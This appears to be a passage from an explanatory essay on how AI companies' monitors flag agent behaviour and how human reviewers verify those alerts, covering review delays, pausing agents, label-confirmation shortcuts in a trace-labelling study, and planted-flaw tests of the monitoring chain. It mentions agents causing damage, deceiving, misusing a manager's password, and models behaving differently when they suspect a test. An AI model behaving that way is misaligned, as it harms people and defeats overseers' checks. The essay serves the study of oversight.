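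Nearly 90% of the time between the behaviour and the end of the run therefore came after a person had started to look. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. The timeline doesn't show how much of the 2.5 hours the reviewer spent establishing what had happened, and how much they spent deciding what to do or finding someone with the authority to stop the run. A better alert would help the reviewer establish what had happened sooner, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who is already sure and is waiting for permission.

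Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total of three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. Companies would also have to report each delay separately, to show which stages take longest. Anthropic has said that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. That may be fast enough to discover a recurring problem in a model's behavior, but it is much too slow to interrupt an agent that is causing damage.

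Pausing the agent before verifying the alert can reduce the harm. A pause is usually much less disruptive than ending a training run, because the work can continue if the alert turns out to be false. In the running example there are about eleven false alerts for each correct one, so pausing on every alert makes sense if the harm a misbehaving agent could do during the check is more than eleven times as bad as the disruption caused by an unnecessary pause.

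According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI seems to expect its staff either to establish quickly that a flag is false or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. Like the instruction to Swedish radiologists to recall women with the highest AI scores, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reject the alert. If the same expectation applied in September and nobody paused the run earlier, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit by two hours.

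Some safeguards take effect before any human review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action, such as classifiers and restricted environments. Blocking an action gives the reviewer time to check it, but a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge of alerts. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only about 50 a week, clearing the backlog could take years. Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, but the filter deals with nearly all of them, so the danger is a surge in the flags that get through it. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, and if the flags all described one attack, reviewers wouldn't need to read every one before stopping it.

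### Confirming four labels in one step

Even when a reviewer has the full record, their verdict may not show that they examined it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) provides an example involving software that labels AI agents' records. The researchers gave agents school maths problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Simple programs then labelled each record according to whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent had recovered from a wrong result, whether that result had mattered to the answer, and whether the agent had checked it.

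A label could be correct under the software's rules and still mislead. In one record, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent used 6 instead, without comment, and reached the correct answer. The software recorded that the agent had recovered but had not checked the result, because it counted only a repeated calculation as a check. Someone who read only "not checked" might conclude that the agent had trusted the calculator blindly, when it had ignored the calculator's mistake.

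Labels can also make an agent appear responsible for a fault that lies elsewhere. In a chemistry test with no planted errors, one model seemed to answer only 52% of questions correctly. In many of its records, the server had failed to process the model's request for data and had returned the request as plain text. On the records that the server handled properly, the model was right 97% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the label "wrong answer" would miss the server's failure, which was visible in the record.

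One of the researchers then reviewed 90 of the 180 records from a pilot test, with the automatic labels on screen. For 67 of the 90, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. Later, two people judged 40 randomly chosen records without being able to see the labels or the first reviewer's answers. The table shows how often each person agreed with the software on the records that could be compared.

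| Automatic label | Reviewer who saw the labels | First blind annotator | Second blind annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agent recovered from a wrong result | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Wrong result mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Agent checked the result | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

All 67 agreements about final answers came from one-step confirmations. A one-step confirmation looks the same whether the reviewer read the record carefully and found every label right or didn't read it at all, so the perfect agreement can't show that the labels were right. The blind annotators' agreement is much better evidence, because they reached the same judgments without seeing the labels. The question about final answers was also the easiest, since it only required comparing a number with the known answer.

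The perfect scores for recovery and for whether the wrong result mattered have a different weakness. After the first round of review, Adeniji and colleagues improved the labeling program, partly to fix mistakes the review had exposed, and then compared the new labels with the reviewer's answers for the same records. Before the change, the program and the reviewer had agreed on whether the wrong result mattered in only 14 of 18 records. The researchers say the later agreement should count as an upper limit.

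They found the label for checking the least reliable. The software and the reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 records (83%), but a program that labeled every record "not checked" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 (93%), because the reviewer judged that the agent had really checked the result in only six. The reviewer agreed with only 4 of the 16 checks the software reported. Most of the others were repeated calculations that the software mislabeled as checks, for example by an agent stuck in a loop.

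Even the 83% agreement may reflect the one-step confirmations more than the software's accuracy, because each confirmed record automatically counts as an agreement. If all 67 confirmed records are among the 81, the reviewer disagreed with the software in all 14 cases where they answered this question separately. The reviewer may have answered separately only when something needed correcting, which would be a reasonable way to work. But without knowing how carefully they read the other 67, nobody can tell how many mistakes they missed.

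The blind annotators agreed with the label for checking less often than the first reviewer, on 78% and 68% of records. Seeing the labels may have influenced the first reviewer, just as seeing the findings on screen may have influenced the people who reviewed video ads. But the first reviewer also chose which records to read, often guided by the software's flags, while the annotators received a random selection, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of seeing the labels.

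The annotators also disagreed in a quarter of the records about whether the agent had checked something. When checks are rare, that level of agreement is only a little better than chance, which suggests that the question was unclear. If people can't agree on whether an agent "checked" something, an inspector's accuracy on that question can't be measured reliably. The drug company that had no standard for spots on its stoppers had the same problem.

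In another part of the study, the annotators looked at individual wrong results from the calculator. They agreed on which value the agent used afterwards in 32 of 35 cases, but they agreed on whether the agent had replaced a wrong value without saying so in only 24 of 42. They disagreed on the second question partly because one annotator counted cases where the agent had repeated the calculation as replacements and the other didn't.

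Alerts about AI agents are probably also harder to verify when they are vague. Two reviewers should be able to agree on whether "the agent used the manager's password at step 212", but they would need a shared definition of deception to agree on whether "the agent behaved deceptively". A monitor that reports both claims should let the reviewer confirm or reject each one separately.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend keeping the automatic label, its evidence and any human correction together rather than overwriting the label. A company could then see how often its reviewers change labels. It could also record whether they opened the transcript and which steps they looked at. These records wouldn't prove that a reviewer understood the transcript, but the company could use them to identify verdicts given without opening it, which don't count as verification.

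### What nobody has tested

The agreement figures in that study come from three people and school maths problems. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a test of the people who review alerts at AI companies. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

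Outside reviews of the companies' reports don't fill this gap. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the section on the risk of harmful behaviour by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the method but agrees that the risk is low.

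METR calls its review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions during that process. For this review, METR did not have the flagged transcripts or the human reviewers' verdicts, so it could assess Anthropic's reasoning about its monitoring but not the reviewers' accuracy.

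Another review of the same report, though hardly independent, identified two problems that a reader could not have found from the report alone. Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to the iXBT article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified and noted that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

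Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent records to see which ones the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI missed. Pistillo and colleagues propose extending such tests to the people who review the monitors' alerts. A company would plant flaws throughout its agents' work, such as a backdoor in a code change, and report the share that neither the monitors nor the people caught. Pistillo and colleagues cite as precedents airport screening and US medical laboratories, which must process, alongside real patients' samples, test samples whose known results are withheld from them.

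The proposed figure covers the whole chain, so it wouldn't show where the chain fails. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws with these results:

| Stage | Flaws that get through | Flaws lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the record | 90 | 10 |
| Filter keeps the flag | 60 | 30 |
| Reviewer confirms it | 48 | 12 |

The overall miss rate is 52%, mostly because the filter removed flaws before the reviewers could see them. The reviewers caught 80% of the flaws they saw, and training them would recover at most 12 more. Pistillo and colleagues describe human reviewers as the last line of defence when the monitors fail, but reviewers who see only filtered flags cannot catch the 40 flaws the filter removed.

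The company might also learn almost nothing about its reviewers from the test. If they see only one flag in 2,000, a planted flaw may never reach them unless the filter ranks it among the most serious. To measure the reviewers, the company would have to place some cases directly in their queue. Five a week out of 50 would give 260 in a year, enough to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within roughly five percentage points.

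A miss rate also does not measure false confirmations. To measure those, the company would need to plant flagged records that it knows are sound, including some where the innocent explanation is in the record but not in the summary. It could then determine how many mistakes come from the summary by comparing reviewers who receive only the summary with reviewers who open the record.

In a live system, a reviewer who mistakes a planted case for a genuine alert might stop a real training run. To prevent this, a company could tell reviewers that a case was planted as soon as they confirm it, as airport software does, but this would also teach them what planted cases look like.

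Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how well the system detects real problems, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The measured rate might therefore apply only to reviewers who keep getting planted cases.
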